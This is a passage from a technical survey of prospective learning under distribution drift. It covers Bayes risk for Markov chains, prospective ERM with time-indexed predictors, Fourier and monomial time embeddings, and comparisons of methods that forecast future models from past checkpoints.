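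With discounting, the early steps count. The Bayes risk is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} (1-\gamma)\gamma^{k-1}\left(\frac{1}{2} - \frac{0.8^k}{2}\right) = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{0.8\,(1-\gamma)}{2\,(1 - 0.8\gamma)}$$

For $\gamma = 0.9$ this is $0.5 - 0.08/0.56 = 0.357$. The best constant prediction is the opposite of today's state, repeated forever. It is wrong whenever the chain is back in today's state, which has probability $q_k$, so its risk is

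$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{0.8\,(1-\gamma)}{2\,(1 + 0.8\gamma)}$$

or about 0.477. It does well on odd steps and badly on even ones, and the two nearly cancel out.

| Discount $\gamma$ | Average distance ahead | Bayes risk | Best constant prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 step | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 0.8 | 5 steps | 0.278 | 0.451 |
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 0.357 | 0.477 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 0.481 | 0.498 |

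The same chain is thus highly predictable or barely predictable, depending on how far ahead the learner must predict. A learner that sees each new state before predicting the next has an easier problem, and its error stays at only 0.1 indefinitely.

Whether prospecting is possible depends on whether the influence of today's state fades. De Silva and colleagues write that prospecting is impossible for any process with an invariant distribution, meaning a set of probabilities for the states that stays the same from one step to the next. That claim is too strong, because a chain that alternates between two states at every step has such a distribution, with probability one half for each state, yet today's state determines all later ones.

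### Trends, and futures that depend on the forecast

A steady trend never returns to an earlier state. Suppose that the inputs lie within 1 unit of a centre that moves at a constant speed, and that each input's label is the side of the centre it lies on. The starting point and the speed determine the right answer at every future time. But if a learner's estimate of the speed is off by 0.001 units per step, then after 1,000 steps its threshold is 1 unit from the true centre, at the edge of the inputs. From then on it gives every input the same answer and is wrong half the time. An estimate ten times as accurate delays this until step 10,000, but the average error rate over an infinite future is still 1/2.

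Only an exact estimate avoids this. Enough data can identify the right speed in a finite list, but not among all the real numbers. De Silva lists families with a continuous range of drift rates or periods as an open problem for the theory. The argument above shows that this trend is not learnable under the undiscounted average, but with a discount the same small error in the speed matters very little. The same problem arises for cycles if the period need not be a whole number of steps. A calendar with exactly 365 days in every year drifts from the seasons by about a quarter of a day each year. It works well for a lifetime, but after about 750 years midwinter falls on the old date of midsummer.

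When the future depends on the learner's output, its predictability depends on the learner as well as the outside world. Any rule is perfect if every label matches the prediction, and always wrong if every label is the opposite. De Silva and colleagues give the example of a two-state chain whose probability of staying in the same state depends on the latest prediction. They report a Bayes risk of 0.357 for it, but they set the probability to 0.1 for both predictions, so the prediction has no effect and the example reduces to the chain above. Agents that do alter their data also have to plan.

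### Two futures with the same past

The calculations so far assume that we know the kind of process we are facing. Suppose instead that there are two possibilities. In process A, the labels alternate between 0 and 1 forever. Process B is identical until today, but from tomorrow each label is the opposite of A's. The records up to today are the same, so any learner makes the same forecasts from them in both cases. Since every forecast that is right for A is wrong for B, a learner that does better than a coin toss on one process does worse on the other. A longer record up to today would not help.

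Tomorrow's label will show which of the two processes is real, but a departure could also come later. Suppose a family contains A and, for every date $T$, a process $B_T$ that departs from A after $T$. The learner can never distinguish A from the processes that have yet to depart, so the family is not even weakly learnable. Any finite subset of the family is strongly learnable, because once the last departure date has passed, the learner can identify the process from the record. The learnability theorem of De Silva and colleagues also applies only to finite families.

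A learner can still predict A by treating a departure on any particular date as very unlikely. This may be sensible, but the low probability comes from the learner's prior beliefs, not from the record. The learner needs an assumption that excludes one of the futures, and this assumption differs for each kind of predictable change.

For a cycle, the assumption is a limit on the period. If two noise-free sequences have periods of at most 10 and agree for 20 steps, they agree forever. Assuming only that some period exists is not enough, because a process can alternate between two labels for 1,000 steps and then give the opposite labels for the next 1,000, even though it repeats exactly every 2,000 steps.

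A Markov chain is assumed to have a finite set of states and fixed probabilities of moving between them. Some states must therefore recur, and the learner can count what followed them. A process whose behaviour later changes would need a new state or new probabilities.

Predicting a trend requires an assumption about its shape. If we assume it is a straight line, we can predict its entire future, but if we assume only that it is smooth, we can predict just the near future. For example, suppose we know today's level and slope exactly, and the slope can change by at most 0.0001 per step. A straight-line forecast is then off by at most about 0.005 after 10 steps, but could be off by about 50 after 1,000.

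An assumption that suits one process can be useless for another. De Silva reports that a neural network given the time as sines and cosines learned periodic tasks but failed on a linear drift. When given powers of the time ($t$, $t^2$ and so on) instead, it learned the drift but failed on the periodic tasks.

### Processes that defeat every predictor

Process B changes its behaviour at a particular date. Even if we exclude such changes by considering only processes that are *stationary* and *ergodic*, no learning method works for every such process. In a stationary process, the probability of any pattern is the same whenever we start watching. If the process is also ergodic, averages over a single long record approach the true expected values.

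*Limits to consistent on-line forecasting for ergodic time series* (Györfi, Morvai and Yakowitz, 1998) gives a short proof of a theorem by Bailey and Ryabko. For any method of estimating the probability that the next value in a sequence of zeros and ones is 1, there is a stationary ergodic process for which, with probability at least 1/8, the estimate is off by at least 1/4 infinitely many times.

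The proof uses a hidden counter. It goes from 0 to 1 to 2, and after that it either rises by one or drops back to 0 at each step, with equal probability. An observer sees only a digit assigned to each count. The digit is 0 for counts 0 and 1, and 1 for even counts from 2 upwards. The person building the process chooses the digits for odd counts from 3 upwards based on the prediction method.

When the counter reaches a new even height for the first time, the observer has never seen the digit for the next count. If the method is more likely than not to give a 1 a probability below 1/4 at that point, the builder makes the digit a 1. The true probability of a 1 is then 1/2, because the counter rises half the time. Otherwise the builder makes the digit a 0, and the true probability of a 1 is zero. This repeats the two-futures argument with a new pair of futures at each such height.

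These errors quickly become rare because new heights do (the counter takes about a million steps to reach 20). Györfi and colleagues point out that some methods converge in probability, meaning that the chance of a sizeable error at any given step shrinks to zero over time. De Silva and colleagues cite this literature as showing that no consistent estimator exists, which is true in the stricter sense of consistency, where sizeable errors must eventually stop for good.

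A more modest goal is to find the best prediction from only the last $N$ values. If there are finitely many possible values, the learner can do this by finding earlier occurrences of the latest $N$ values and averaging what came next. If there are infinitely many, every method can fail in the strict sense, even for $N = 1$. The counterexample is a Markov chain with an infinite list of states that keeps reaching states the learner has not seen before.

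### When learning is possible without independence

In *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible*, Hanneke (2017) asks which input processes allow learning at all. The inputs can come from any process, but the label is always the same noise-free function of the input, $Y_t = f^*(X_t)$. Learning succeeds if the long-run average loss approaches zero for every function $f^*$.

The answer is a condition on the inputs. Let $\hat\mu(A)$ be the long-run share of inputs that fall in a set $A$, again defined with a limit superior. For every sequence of sets $A_1 \supseteq A_2 \supseteq \dots$ that shrinks to the empty set, the condition requires

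$$\lim_{k\to\infty} E[\hat\mu(A_k)] = 0$$

We can also state the condition by dividing the possible inputs into a countable list of cells. As the record grows, the long-run share of inputs that land in cells with no past examples must shrink to zero. All stationary processes meet the condition, and so do some processes whose long-run frequencies never settle. Hanneke proves that the condition is necessary and sufficient for learning to succeed, both for a learner that fixes its rule after the training data and for a *self-adaptive* learner, which keeps adjusting its rule to new inputs without seeing their labels.

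A single self-adaptive method works on every process that meets the condition, but no single method that fixes its rule after training does, at least when the set of possible inputs is uncountable, as with real numbers. A learner that doesn't use incoming data therefore needs more information about the process in advance.

Hanneke excludes labels that depend on time. We can include them by making the time part of the input, since the label is then a fixed function of the input. But the time never repeats. If $A_k$ contains all inputs with times from $k$ onwards, the long-run share of inputs in $A_k$ is 1 for every $k$, so the condition fails. No method can learn every function of time, so a learner that uses the time has to assume something about how the label depends on it. Replacing the time with the day of the week meets the condition if the original inputs meet it on each day of the week,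 but this assumes that the label depends on time only through the day of the week.

A learner also cannot check in advance whether learning is possible. Hanneke proves that, when there are infinitely many possible inputs, no statistical test can reliably determine from the data whether a process allows learning, even if the data keeps growing forever. Hanneke advises assuming that learning is possible and using a method that works whenever it is, because nothing is lost if the assumption is false.

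### Bounds that depend on the amount of drift

Another line of work assumes no particular pattern and asks how the error depends on the amount of change. *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* considers noisy observations of a quantity whose mean $\theta$ moves over time, and estimates the mean at the latest step. With high probability the error is at most

$$\kappa \cdot \min_r \max\left\{D(r),\; \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{r}}\right\}$$

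Here $r$ is the number of recent observations in a window, and $\sigma$ measures the noise. $D(r)$ is the largest gap between the latest mean and the average of the true means over the last 1, 2, 4, … steps, up to $r$. The factor $\kappa$ grows slowly with the length of the record. A longer window reduces the noise but usually adds more error from drift, as in the example of the moving mean. The method does about as well as the best window, even when the speed of the mean isn't known in advance.

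This bound is consistent with the two-futures argument because the bound applies to today's mean, which has already affected the data. To bound the error for tomorrow's mean, we have to add the distance the mean moves overnight, and we can't bound that distance from the data alone.

*Learning under Distributional Drift* (2025) covers learners that influence their own data. It divides the drift at each step into a part that comes from outside and a part that responds to the learner's actions, and bounds the error in terms of both. If both parts are zero, the bound reduces to the usual one for a fixed distribution, which shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps.

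We can't tell from the total amount of drift whether a learner can observe it. *When Can You Correct Distribution Drift in Temporal Graph Generation?* (2026) studies models that generate networks whose links change over time. In one case, the loss was 436 nats higher in the drift period than in the period the model had learned (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits). Changes in the overall frequency of individual features accounted for only 42 nats of this increase. The rest came from how the features depend on one another, which is much harder to estimate from data that arrive during use. In another comparison, a better fit to the old period lowered the loss there from 187 to 145 nats, but the loss in the drift period fell only from 313 to 302.

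### Predictive information

A single number for how predictable a process is would be useful. The leading candidate comes from Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby (2001), in *Predictability, complexity and learning*. *Predictive information* is the mutual information between the past and the future, which is the average number of bits by which knowing the past reduces our uncertainty about the future. If $S$ is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, then

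$$I_{\text{pred}} = S(\text{past}) + S(\text{future}) - S(\text{past and future together})$$

The definition doesn't refer to any learner or set of rules. It measures something different from the undiscounted Bayes risk.

| Process | Predictive information | Bayes risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coin tosses | 0 | 1/2 |
| Chain that stays put with probability 0.1 | 0.53 bits | 1/2 |
| Strict alternation, starting label unknown | 1 bit | 0 |
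| Tosses of a coin with unknown bias $p$ | grows by about half a bit each time the record doubles | approaches the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$ |

The chain's half a bit helps predict the next few steps but not the distant future. The biased coin has unlimited predictive information even though nothing about it changes, because a longer record keeps improving our estimate of the bias. Bialek and colleagues show that a process with $K$ unknown parameters has about $\frac{K}{2}\log_2 N$ bits of predictive information after $N$ observations. If no finite number of parameters describes the process, predictive information can grow faster, as a power of $N$.

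De Silva conjectures that processes with more predictive information need fewer examples to learn prospectively, but no one has proved this. The formula for $K$ parameters suggests the opposite. Bialek and colleagues measure what a learner still has to gain by the extra bits it needs to describe each new observation, compared with someone who knows the rule. This number equals the rate at which predictive information grows, about $0.72\,K/N$ bits after $N$ observations. A process with ten times as many parameters therefore has more predictive information and takes ten times as many observations to reach the same number of extra bits. Longer cycles also generally have more predictive information and take longer to learn. These examples fit better with an earlier idea from the Future Learning Collective, which mentioned predictive information as inspiration for a measure of complexity, with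 more complex sequences needing more data.

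## Rules that take time as an input

Ordinary ERM chooses one predictor and applies it to every later case. *Prospective ERM*, which De Silva and colleagues proposed in 2024, chooses a sequence of predictors $h = (h_1, h_2, \dots)$, one for each time step. A single program can represent the whole infinite sequence by taking the time $s$ along with the input $x$ and returning $h_s(x)$. The learner still selects a sequence by its error on past data, so the method works only if a sequence's past errors predict its future errors well.

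### How prospective ERM chooses

At step $t$ the learner does the following.

1. It takes a set $H_t$ of candidate sequences. The set is small at first and grows as data accumulate.
2. For each candidate, it computes the average loss over the first $m$ steps, for every $m$ from some starting point $u_t$ up to $t$. Data from step $s$ test only the predictor $h_s$.
3. It takes the highest of these averages as the candidate's score.
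4. It chooses the candidate with the lowest score.

In symbols,

$$\hat h = \arg\min_{h \in H_t} \; \max_{u_t \le m \le t} \; \frac{1}{m} \sum_{s=1}^{m} \ell(h_s(x_s), y_s)$$

The learner scores each rule by its highest average error because the loss over the future is a limit superior. Suppose rule A is right for 1 step, wrong for 2, right for 4 and so on, while rule B is wrong half the time throughout. At step 127, A's average error is 0.33 and B's is 0.5. But A's average was 0.67 at step 63 and will be 0.67 again at step 255. A learner that considers all the averages from step 50 onwards gives A a score of 0.67 and chooses B, which has the lower limit superior.

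De Silva suggests setting $u_t = t$ in practice, which leaves only the average over the whole record, and writes that this changes how much data is needed but not the eventual guarantee. That is true if the averages converge, as they do for periodic processes. The claim fails in the example, because the shortcut would choose A at step 127.

### The theorem and its two conditions

The main theorem in the 2024 paper states that prospective ERM is a strong prospective learner for a finite family of processes, meaning that its risk gets arbitrarily close to the Bayes risk, if two conditions hold. One is *consistency*. As the candidate set grows, it must come to contain sequences whose risk is close to the Bayes risk:

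$$\lim_{t \to \infty} E\Bigl[\inf_{h \in H_t} R_t(h) - R_t^*\Bigr] = 0$$

The other is *uniform concentration*. The score on past data must approach the loss over the whole future, for all candidates at once:

$$E\Bigl[\max_{h \in H_t} \Bigl| L_t(h) - \max_{u_t \le m \le t} \frac{1}{m} \sum_{s=1}^{m} \ell(h_s(x_s), y_s) \Bigr|\Bigr] \le \gamma_t, \qquad \gamma_t \to 0$$

The proof works like the argument about the kiosk's three rules. Suppose every candidate's score is within $\gamma$ of its future loss, and the best candidate's future loss is within $\epsilon$ of the Bayes risk. The chosen sequence's future loss is at most $\gamma$ above its score. That score is no higher than the best candidate's score, and the best candidate's score is at most $\gamma$ above its future loss. The chosen sequence's future loss is therefore within $\epsilon + 2\gamma$ of the Bayes risk. Most of the full proof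 deals with the randomness in both conditions.

Uniform concentration is the harder condition to meet because some rules follow a pattern up to the present and then break it. A candidate set that grows slowly enough excludes these rules. Suppose two noise-free tasks with opposite labels alternate at every step. The candidates are the rule that alternates forever and, for each $T$, a rule that alternates until step $T$ and then always gives the odd-step answers. The learner admits the rule that breaks at $T$ only once it has $T^2$ steps of data. At step 10,000, the latest break among the candidates is at step 100. That rule has been wrong on half of the 9,900 steps since then, so its average error is 0.495, close to its long-run error of 0.5. In general, the gap is at most $0.5/\sqrt{t}$, which shrinks to zero.

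A second theorem generalises this idea. If some countable list of sequences contains near-optimal ones for every process in the family, the sequences can be admitted slowly enough to meet both conditions. However, the pace in the proof depends on the probabilities of the processes, so someone who has only data knows that a suitable pace exists but not what it is.

### Limits of the theorem

The theorem covers only finite families because no waiting time is long enough if the pattern can break at any date, as with the two futures that share a past. The learner is also slow to react to a break. If the tasks in the example stop alternating at step $T$, the learner keeps alternating until about step $2T$, when the record since the break outweighs the record before it.

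For most families, the theorem doesn't determine how long the wait will be, because it doesn't specify how fast $\gamma_t$ shrinks. Ordinary learning theory gets its rates from measures such as the VC dimension, and De Silva lists finding a similar measure for sequences of predictors as an open problem.

The extension to discounted losses also requires a candidate's excess risk under discounting to be at most a fixed multiple of its excess risk under the plain average. A rule that is wrong for the next 100 steps and right afterward violates this condition, because its excess risk is zero under the plain average but large under discounting. The candidate set must therefore exclude such rules, as it does if all the candidates are periodic.

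Finally, the theorem assumes that the learner finds the candidate with the lowest score. The experiments train networks by gradient descent, which may not find that candidate, and De Silva acknowledges that nobody has closed this gap.

### Periodic processes: one problem per phase

When a process repeats every $T$ steps, the natural candidates are sequences of rules that also repeat every $T$ steps. Learning then splits into $T$ ordinary ERM problems, one for each phase of the cycle. A shop with a weekly cycle would fit one rule to its Mondays, another to its Tuesdays and so on, with about a seventh of the data for each rule.

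Here De Silva and colleagues can say how much data is enough. Let $C$ be the number of rules it takes to approximate every candidate for a single phase. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected risk is within $2\epsilon$ of the best periodic sequence's once

$$t \ge \max\left\{ \frac{64}{\epsilon^2} \log \frac{4\,C^T}{\delta},\; \frac{16\,T}{\epsilon^2} \right\}$$

Since $\log C^T = T \log C$, the required record grows about in proportion to the period.

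The bound's constants are very conservative. For a 40-step cycle in which the right label depends only on the input's sign, so that four rules cover every phase, the bound requires about 383,000 steps with $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$. Without label noise, we can calculate the expected error of a simple lookup table directly. After $t$ steps, each phase has come up $t/40$ times, so the probability that inputs of a given sign have never appeared in it is $2^{-t/40}$. In those cases the table's prediction is a guess, so its expected error is half that probability, or 0.25 after 40 steps, 0.016 after 200 and 0.0005 after 400.

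If the period is unknown, the learner can include sequences of every period among its candidates. The list is still countable, so the theorem applies as long as the family sets an upper limit on the period.

Splitting the data by phase increases error at first when the phases differ only slightly. In an example from the 2024 paper, two classes follow Gaussian distributions with means $-\mu$ and $\mu$, and on every other step both means shift by $\Delta$. Let $\mu$ and the standard deviation be 1 and let $\Delta$ be 0.4, with equal numbers of examples from each class and phase. After 12 steps, a single threshold for all the data is wrong 17.3% of the time, and separate thresholds for the two phases are wrong 17.7% of the time. After 100 steps, the single threshold is wrong 16.5% of the time and the separate thresholds 16.1%. With more phases, each rule gets less data, so separate rules generally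 take more steps to become more accurate than a single rule.

### Giving a network the time

The usual implementation keeps the data in one set and attaches a *time embedding* $\varphi(s)$, a list of numbers that encodes the time, to each example. It then trains a network on $(\varphi(s), x_s)$ to predict $y_s$ in the ordinary way. To predict for a future time $t'$, the user supplies $\varphi(t')$ with the new input. De Silva sums up the thesis with the phrase "time is cheap". The extra input is easy to add, but choosing the right encoding can be difficult.

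The 2024 paper uses a *Fourier embedding*, made up of sine and cosine waves:

$$\varphi_f(t) = \Bigl(\sin\frac{\pi t}{i},\; \cos\frac{\pi t}{i}\Bigr)_{i = 1, 2, \dots, d/2}$$

The $i$-th pair of waves repeats every $2i$ steps, so with $d = 50$ the periods are 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 50. In daily data, the 14-step waves mark the position in a fortnight, and therefore the day of the week, even though no wave has a period of 7. A yearly cycle would need slower waves.

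Bai and colleagues compared this with a *monomial embedding*, made up of powers of the time:

$$\varphi_m(t) = (t, t^2, \dots, t^d)$$

The paper tests a network with a Fourier embedding and one with a monomial embedding on two processes. In the periodic process, two tasks with opposite labels alternated every 10 steps. In the drifting process, the inputs lay in two bands, 10 to 11 units on either side of a centre that moved by $\epsilon$ at each step, and the label was the side of the centre on which the input lay. (The paper's formula compares the input with $t$, but presumably should compare it with $\epsilon t$.) The network with the Fourier embedding did best on the periodic process but failed on the drifting one, and the network with the monomial embedding did the reverse.

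De Silva says the Fourier embedding fails because waves can't represent a straight line. The embedding still identifies the date, because its 25 pairs of waves together take more than 53 billion steps to repeat. Every step in any realistic record therefore has its own code, and a network can fit a drift within that record. After the record ends, each wave keeps returning to values it has had before, so nothing in the input leads the network to continue the trend.

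Powers of the time have the opposite weakness. A polynomial of degree $d$ crosses zero at most $d$ times, so it can't follow an endless cycle. High powers are also risky for long forecasts. An error of one millionth in the coefficient of $t^2$ changes the output by 0.16 at step 400 but by 100 at step 10,000. The drift test allowed fairly large errors because it had no inputs within 10 units of the centre, so a threshold could be up to 10 units off without causing a mistake.

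The frequencies of the waves matter too. A wave with a period of 41 steps is half a cycle out of phase with a 40-step pattern after 820 steps. De Silva and colleagues also tried the frequencies that the Transformer, the architecture behind most language models, uses to encode word positions, and got poor results on their tasks with handwritten digits. They point out that many of those waves are so slow that their values barely change.

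Where the embedding enters the network can matter. De Silva and colleagues say in their slides on the method that it can enter near the first layers or the last. But on CIFAR-10, attaching the embedding to the raw image raised the risk by almost 0.2 compared with adding it after the layers that process the image.

Researchers don't yet know whether one embedding could work for every process. Giving the network both waves and powers of time would not be enough, because a rise at the end of a short record fits both a steady trend and the upward half of a slow wave. Something else would still have to determine which continuation the network predicts.

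### The 2024 experiments

De Silva and colleagues tested prospective ERM on synthetic data, CIFAR-10, and MNIST (a standard collection of handwritten digits). Each stream had 50,000 samples, one per time step, though an appendix gives 10,000 for the synthetic data. At 15 to 40 points along a stream, they trained a new network on the data so far and measured its average error on the rest of the stream, without further training. They ran each experiment with five random seeds.

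The synthetic stream switched between two tasks every 20 steps. In one task the label was the sign of the input, and in the other it was the opposite sign. The image streams cycled through four tasks, switching every 10 steps. The tasks used classes 1–5, 4–7, 6–9 and 8–10, and the labels in each task started from 1. A picture from class 6, for example, had the label 3 in the second task and 1 in the third.

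| Data | Chance error | Prospective ERM, as De Silva reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.5 | zero by about step 400 |
| MNIST | 0.742 | below 0.1 by step 2,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.742 | below 0.2 by step 15,000 |

None of the baselines (Follow-the-Leader, online gradient descent and Bayesian gradient descent) came close to these figures. De Silva describes Follow-the-Leader as at or near chance throughout. On the image tasks, however, even a fixed rule can do much better than chance. Classes 1, 2, 3 and 10 each appear in only one task, so a fixed rule can always label them correctly. For each of the other classes, it can use the label from the task in which that class is more common. If it also recognises every picture, it is wrong 35% of the time. Prospective ERM clearly beats this figure too, but by much less than it beats chance.

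Because the researchers froze each baseline's current rule before scoring it, the test also can't distinguish a good tracker from a useless one. The synthetic labels have no noise, so a learner that always applied the task of the latest example would be wrong only on the first step after each switch, or 5% of the time. Once frozen, its rule would be wrong half the time. Freezing the rule is fair only if the system will receive no more labels.

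The streams also suited the method. The synthetic cycle and the image cycle both last 40 steps, and the embedding contains waves with the same period. In the synthetic stream, the sign of $\sin(\pi t/20)$ gives the current task at all but two steps of the cycle, and the cosine distinguishes those two. The network therefore had to find one useful pair of waves among 25 and learn to combine it with the sign of the input. It needed about 400 steps, roughly as many as the lookup table, which is given the period from the start.

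De Silva and colleagues had a good reason to build their own streams, since the tasks in existing continual learning benchmarks follow no predictable order. They left out standard forecasting methods because these usually ignore the accompanying inputs, predict only a preset distance ahead and can't handle images. But they could still have included a time-aware baseline, such as a separate classifier for each phase. Without one, the results show that knowing the time helps, but not how well a single network with an embedding uses it.

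On the images, the network probably does better than a separate classifier for each phase would. By step 2,000, each of the 40 phases has supplied only 50 digits, from up to five classes, while each task has supplied 500. An error below 0.1 suggests that the network pooled data from phases with the same task.

### Decision trees, irregular data and training in one pass

A decision tree classifies a case with a series of yes-or-no questions about its inputs. *Gradient boosting* builds many small trees in turn, each correcting the errors of the previous ones. Bai and colleagues gave boosted trees the Fourier embedding and tested them on the periodic process and on a partly random one, adding two noise inputs to each. The trees approached the Bayes risk on both processes, and did so faster than a neural network with the same embedding. Boosted trees without time as an input did not converge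 consistently.

For the periodic process, a tree needs to split on only two things, the 20-step wave and the sign of the input. Neither split is useful without the other, which makes the pair harder to find for an algorithm that adds splits one at a time, but the trees evidently found it. The result shows that models other than neural networks can benefit from a time input. It doesn't show how trees would handle a trend. An ordinary tree gives the same answer for all times after its last split on time, so it can't extend a straight line.

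Bai and colleagues also relaxed the assumption of exactly one sample per step by drawing the number of samples at each step from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1. This leaves about 37% of steps empty and puts more than one sample in others. The network with a time input did about as well as before. We would expect this if the network learns from each sample's date, since the order and spacing of the samples then don't matter.

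Memory was more of a problem. A network that trained repeatedly on stored data reached the best possible risk on the periodic process after about 250 samples, while one that saw each sample only once needed nearly ten times as many.

### When the task switches at random

The 2024 experiments also included streams in which chance partly determined the task. Two groups of tasks alternated in 10-step blocks, and within a block the current task continued at each step with probability 0.8. Prospective ERM again approached the Bayes risk. De Silva writes that the order of tasks within a block can't be predicted from time alone and that the learner "must model the Markov dynamics".

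But the network's only inputs were the time and the case to classify. Without the previous label or task, it could not follow the chain. It could learn which group was active and which answers worked best on average for that group's two tasks.

Suppose that, in the image tasks, either task in a group is equally likely to start a block and the network recognises every picture. In the first group, only classes 4 and 5 appear in both tasks, and the best compromise is wrong 20% of the time. In the second, the shared classes are 8 and 9, and the error is 25%. The average error is about 23%, compared with 35% for the best rule that ignores the time. The 23% is also the prospective Bayes risk, because today's task barely helps to predict which tasks will come up in distant blocks. A network can therefore reach the Bayes risk on this stream without modelling the chain.

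In another experiment, De Silva and colleagues used a chain that stayed on its current task with probability 0.1 and returned to the first task every 10 steps. The time is more informative about the task just after a reset than it is shortly before the next one. With two opposite tasks and no noise, the best rule based on the time has an error rate of 28%, compared with 48% for the best fixed rule. Prospective ERM approached the Bayes risk, but Follow-the-Leader did not.

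Without the resets, the advantage disappeared. Under the plain average, both methods reached the Bayes risk, which a fixed rule can also achieve. Their risks were also similar with a discount factor of 0.95, where a learner that knew the current task could have done better. For the synthetic tasks, the Bayes risk is 0.417 and a clock does not help.

### The clock or the latest label

Instead of the time, the rule can take the previous example and its correct label as input. The table shows the lowest possible error in predicting the next step for each kind of input on these processes, assuming no label noise, perfect recognition of the pictures and full knowledge of how the process works.

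| Process | Neither | Time | Previous example | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite tasks, switch every 20 steps | 0.50 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Image tasks in two groups, random within each | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Opposite tasks, random chain with resets | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Opposite tasks, random chain without resets | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The previous example is more useful than the time in every case except the strict cycle, where the difference is small. However, the figures for the previous example hold only for the next step, while those for the time hold at any distance into the future. When the tasks switch every 20 steps, a rule that takes the current task but not the time as input gets half of its predictions wrong when it predicts ten steps ahead.

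Labels may also come too late. A lender may wait years to find out whether a borrower repaid, so its latest labels describe the conditions of years ago. The date is always available, but a rule based on it takes longer to recover when the pattern breaks, as with the canteen's two cooks.

If the change is slow, recent labels can be enough, without time as an input. *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2026) describes the standard theory for this case, which assumes that the distribution moves by at most $\Delta$ per step in *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions assign to the same event. For instance, if $\Delta$ is 0.0001, the last 100 examples all come from distributions within 0.01 of the present one. Running ordinary ERM on a well-chosen number of recent examples gives a statistically optimal error.

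That optimality applies to arbitrary drift within the limit, so a learner that recognises a pattern in the drift may still do better. The theory is also of little use for tasks that switch. With 10% label noise, switching from one task to its opposite changes the distribution by 0.8 in total variation, and no window of past examples can prepare a rule for the first step after the switch.

A forecast can also use the latest label and the time since it was observed. For the random chain without resets, De Silva and colleagues built a learner that estimates the probabilities of staying and switching from past data, then calculates how likely each state is $k$ steps after the last observed one. With a discount factor of 0.9, its risk approached the Bayes risk of 0.357, which a learner that uses only the time can't reach.

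## Forecasting future models from past ones: results on real data

The tests of time-indexed rules so far used streams that researchers built themselves. Researchers in a related field, *temporal domain generalisation*, have tried to anticipate change in real records such as news archives, satellite images and company databases. Nobody designed the drift in these records, so it may not follow a pattern that a learner could extend.

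### Training on the past, predicting a later period

The records come in periods, such as months or years. A learner trains on the periods up to $T$, in order, and must then predict labels in a later period without any data from it. *FreKoo++* (2026) defines two versions of the task. In one, the learner produces a model for the next period, $T+1$. In the other, it produces a function $\theta(s)$ that gives a model's weights for any future time $s$. (The *weights* of a network, written together as $\theta$, are the numbers that training adjusts.)

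The natural baseline for a forecasted model is the newest trained model. Suppose a company fine-tunes its model every month by continuing to train it on the latest data. Its model then lags behind the drift by at most about a month. Forecasting next month's model is worthwhile only if the forecast performs better than the model the company already has.

Early results with dated records were discouraging. In 2022 Yao and colleagues published Wild-Time, a benchmark of five such datasets, and tested 13 methods on it. *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (Helli, Schnurr and colleagues, 2024) reports that none consistently beat ordinary ERM. But most of those methods look for rules that hold in every period or try to preserve old knowledge, rather than extending a trend.

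### Four ways to forecast

*Gradient interpolation*, which Nasery and colleagues proposed in 2021, makes a network's output change smoothly with time. The network takes time as an input. During training, the method takes the network's output at a time near that of the training example, extends it in a straight line to the example's time, and penalises the network if this extended prediction is wrong. If a borrower's risk score is 0.50 in March and rising by 0.02 a month, the extended prediction for May is 0.54, and training also pushes this value towards the right answer. The trained network should then give sensible answers shortly after the last training period too.

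*Temporal Domain Generalization with Drift-Aware Dynamic Neural Networks* (2022) introduces DRAIN, a method that forecasts a model's weights. In the paper's example, a bank uses borrowers' income, profession and marital status to predict who will default. As conditions change, the weights of a model kept up to date would change too. DRAIN trains a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one item at a time, to predict the next period's weights from the earlier ones.

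A third approach averages the models saved in past periods, known as *checkpoints*, sometimes with more weight on recent ones. The fourth is linear extrapolation, which continues the latest change in the weights:

$$\tilde\theta = \theta_t + \alpha\,(\theta_t - \theta_{t-1})$$

The step size $\alpha$ determines how far to go. With $\alpha = 1$, the forecast repeats the last period's change in full.

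Suppose a tiny network has two weights, $a$ and $b$, and its output for an input $x$ is $\max(0, x-a) + \max(0, x-b)$. Last month training produced $a = 1.0$ and $b = 3.0$, and this month it produced $a = 1.1$ and $b = 3.2$.

| Forecast for next month | $a$ | $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Newest model ($\alpha = 0$) | 1.10 | 3.20 |
| Extrapolation, full step ($\alpha = 1$) | 1.20 | 3.40 |
| Extrapolation, half step ($\alpha = 0.5$) | 1.15 | 3.30 |
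| Average of the two months ($\alpha = -0.5$) | 1.05 | 3.10 |

Averaging the last two checkpoints is the same as moving halfway back from the latest one to the one before it. The formula therefore covers both extrapolating the trend and the more cautious option of moving back towards the earlier checkpoint.

### The comparison with the newest model

Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025) report the most thorough test of averaging and extrapolation in *Temporal Generalization: A Reality Check*. They let no method use data from the future, even to choose its settings. To choose a step size in a given month, they found the one that, applied to the earlier checkpoints, worked best on that month's held-out data. They then used it to forecast later months.

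Two of their tasks used news articles from 2012 to 2016, divided by month. The models were two versions of T5, a language model, with 70 million and 770 million weights. They had to predict text and write summaries, and the test covered the 12 months after each update. Four more tasks came from Wild-Time and used smaller networks:

- predicting the gender label of people in US school yearbook photos from 1930 to 2013
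- sorting news headlines by topic
- sorting the titles of scientific papers by subject
- recognising land use in satellite images

The table shows the average accuracy on these four tasks, in per cent, over the following three to ten years.

| Method | Yearbooks | Headlines | Paper titles | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest model | 92.6 | 70.6 | 47.3 | 32.3 |
| Newest model with shrunken weights | 92.6 | 70.6 | 47.3 | 32.3 |
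| Average of past models | 87.3 | 68.8 | 41.1 | 28.6 |
| Linear extrapolation | 81.8 | 66.3 | 40.7 | 12.5 |
| ERM on all data to date | 92.1 | 69.4 | 42.8 | 32.8 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 92.8 | 70.1 | 43.2 | 18.0 |

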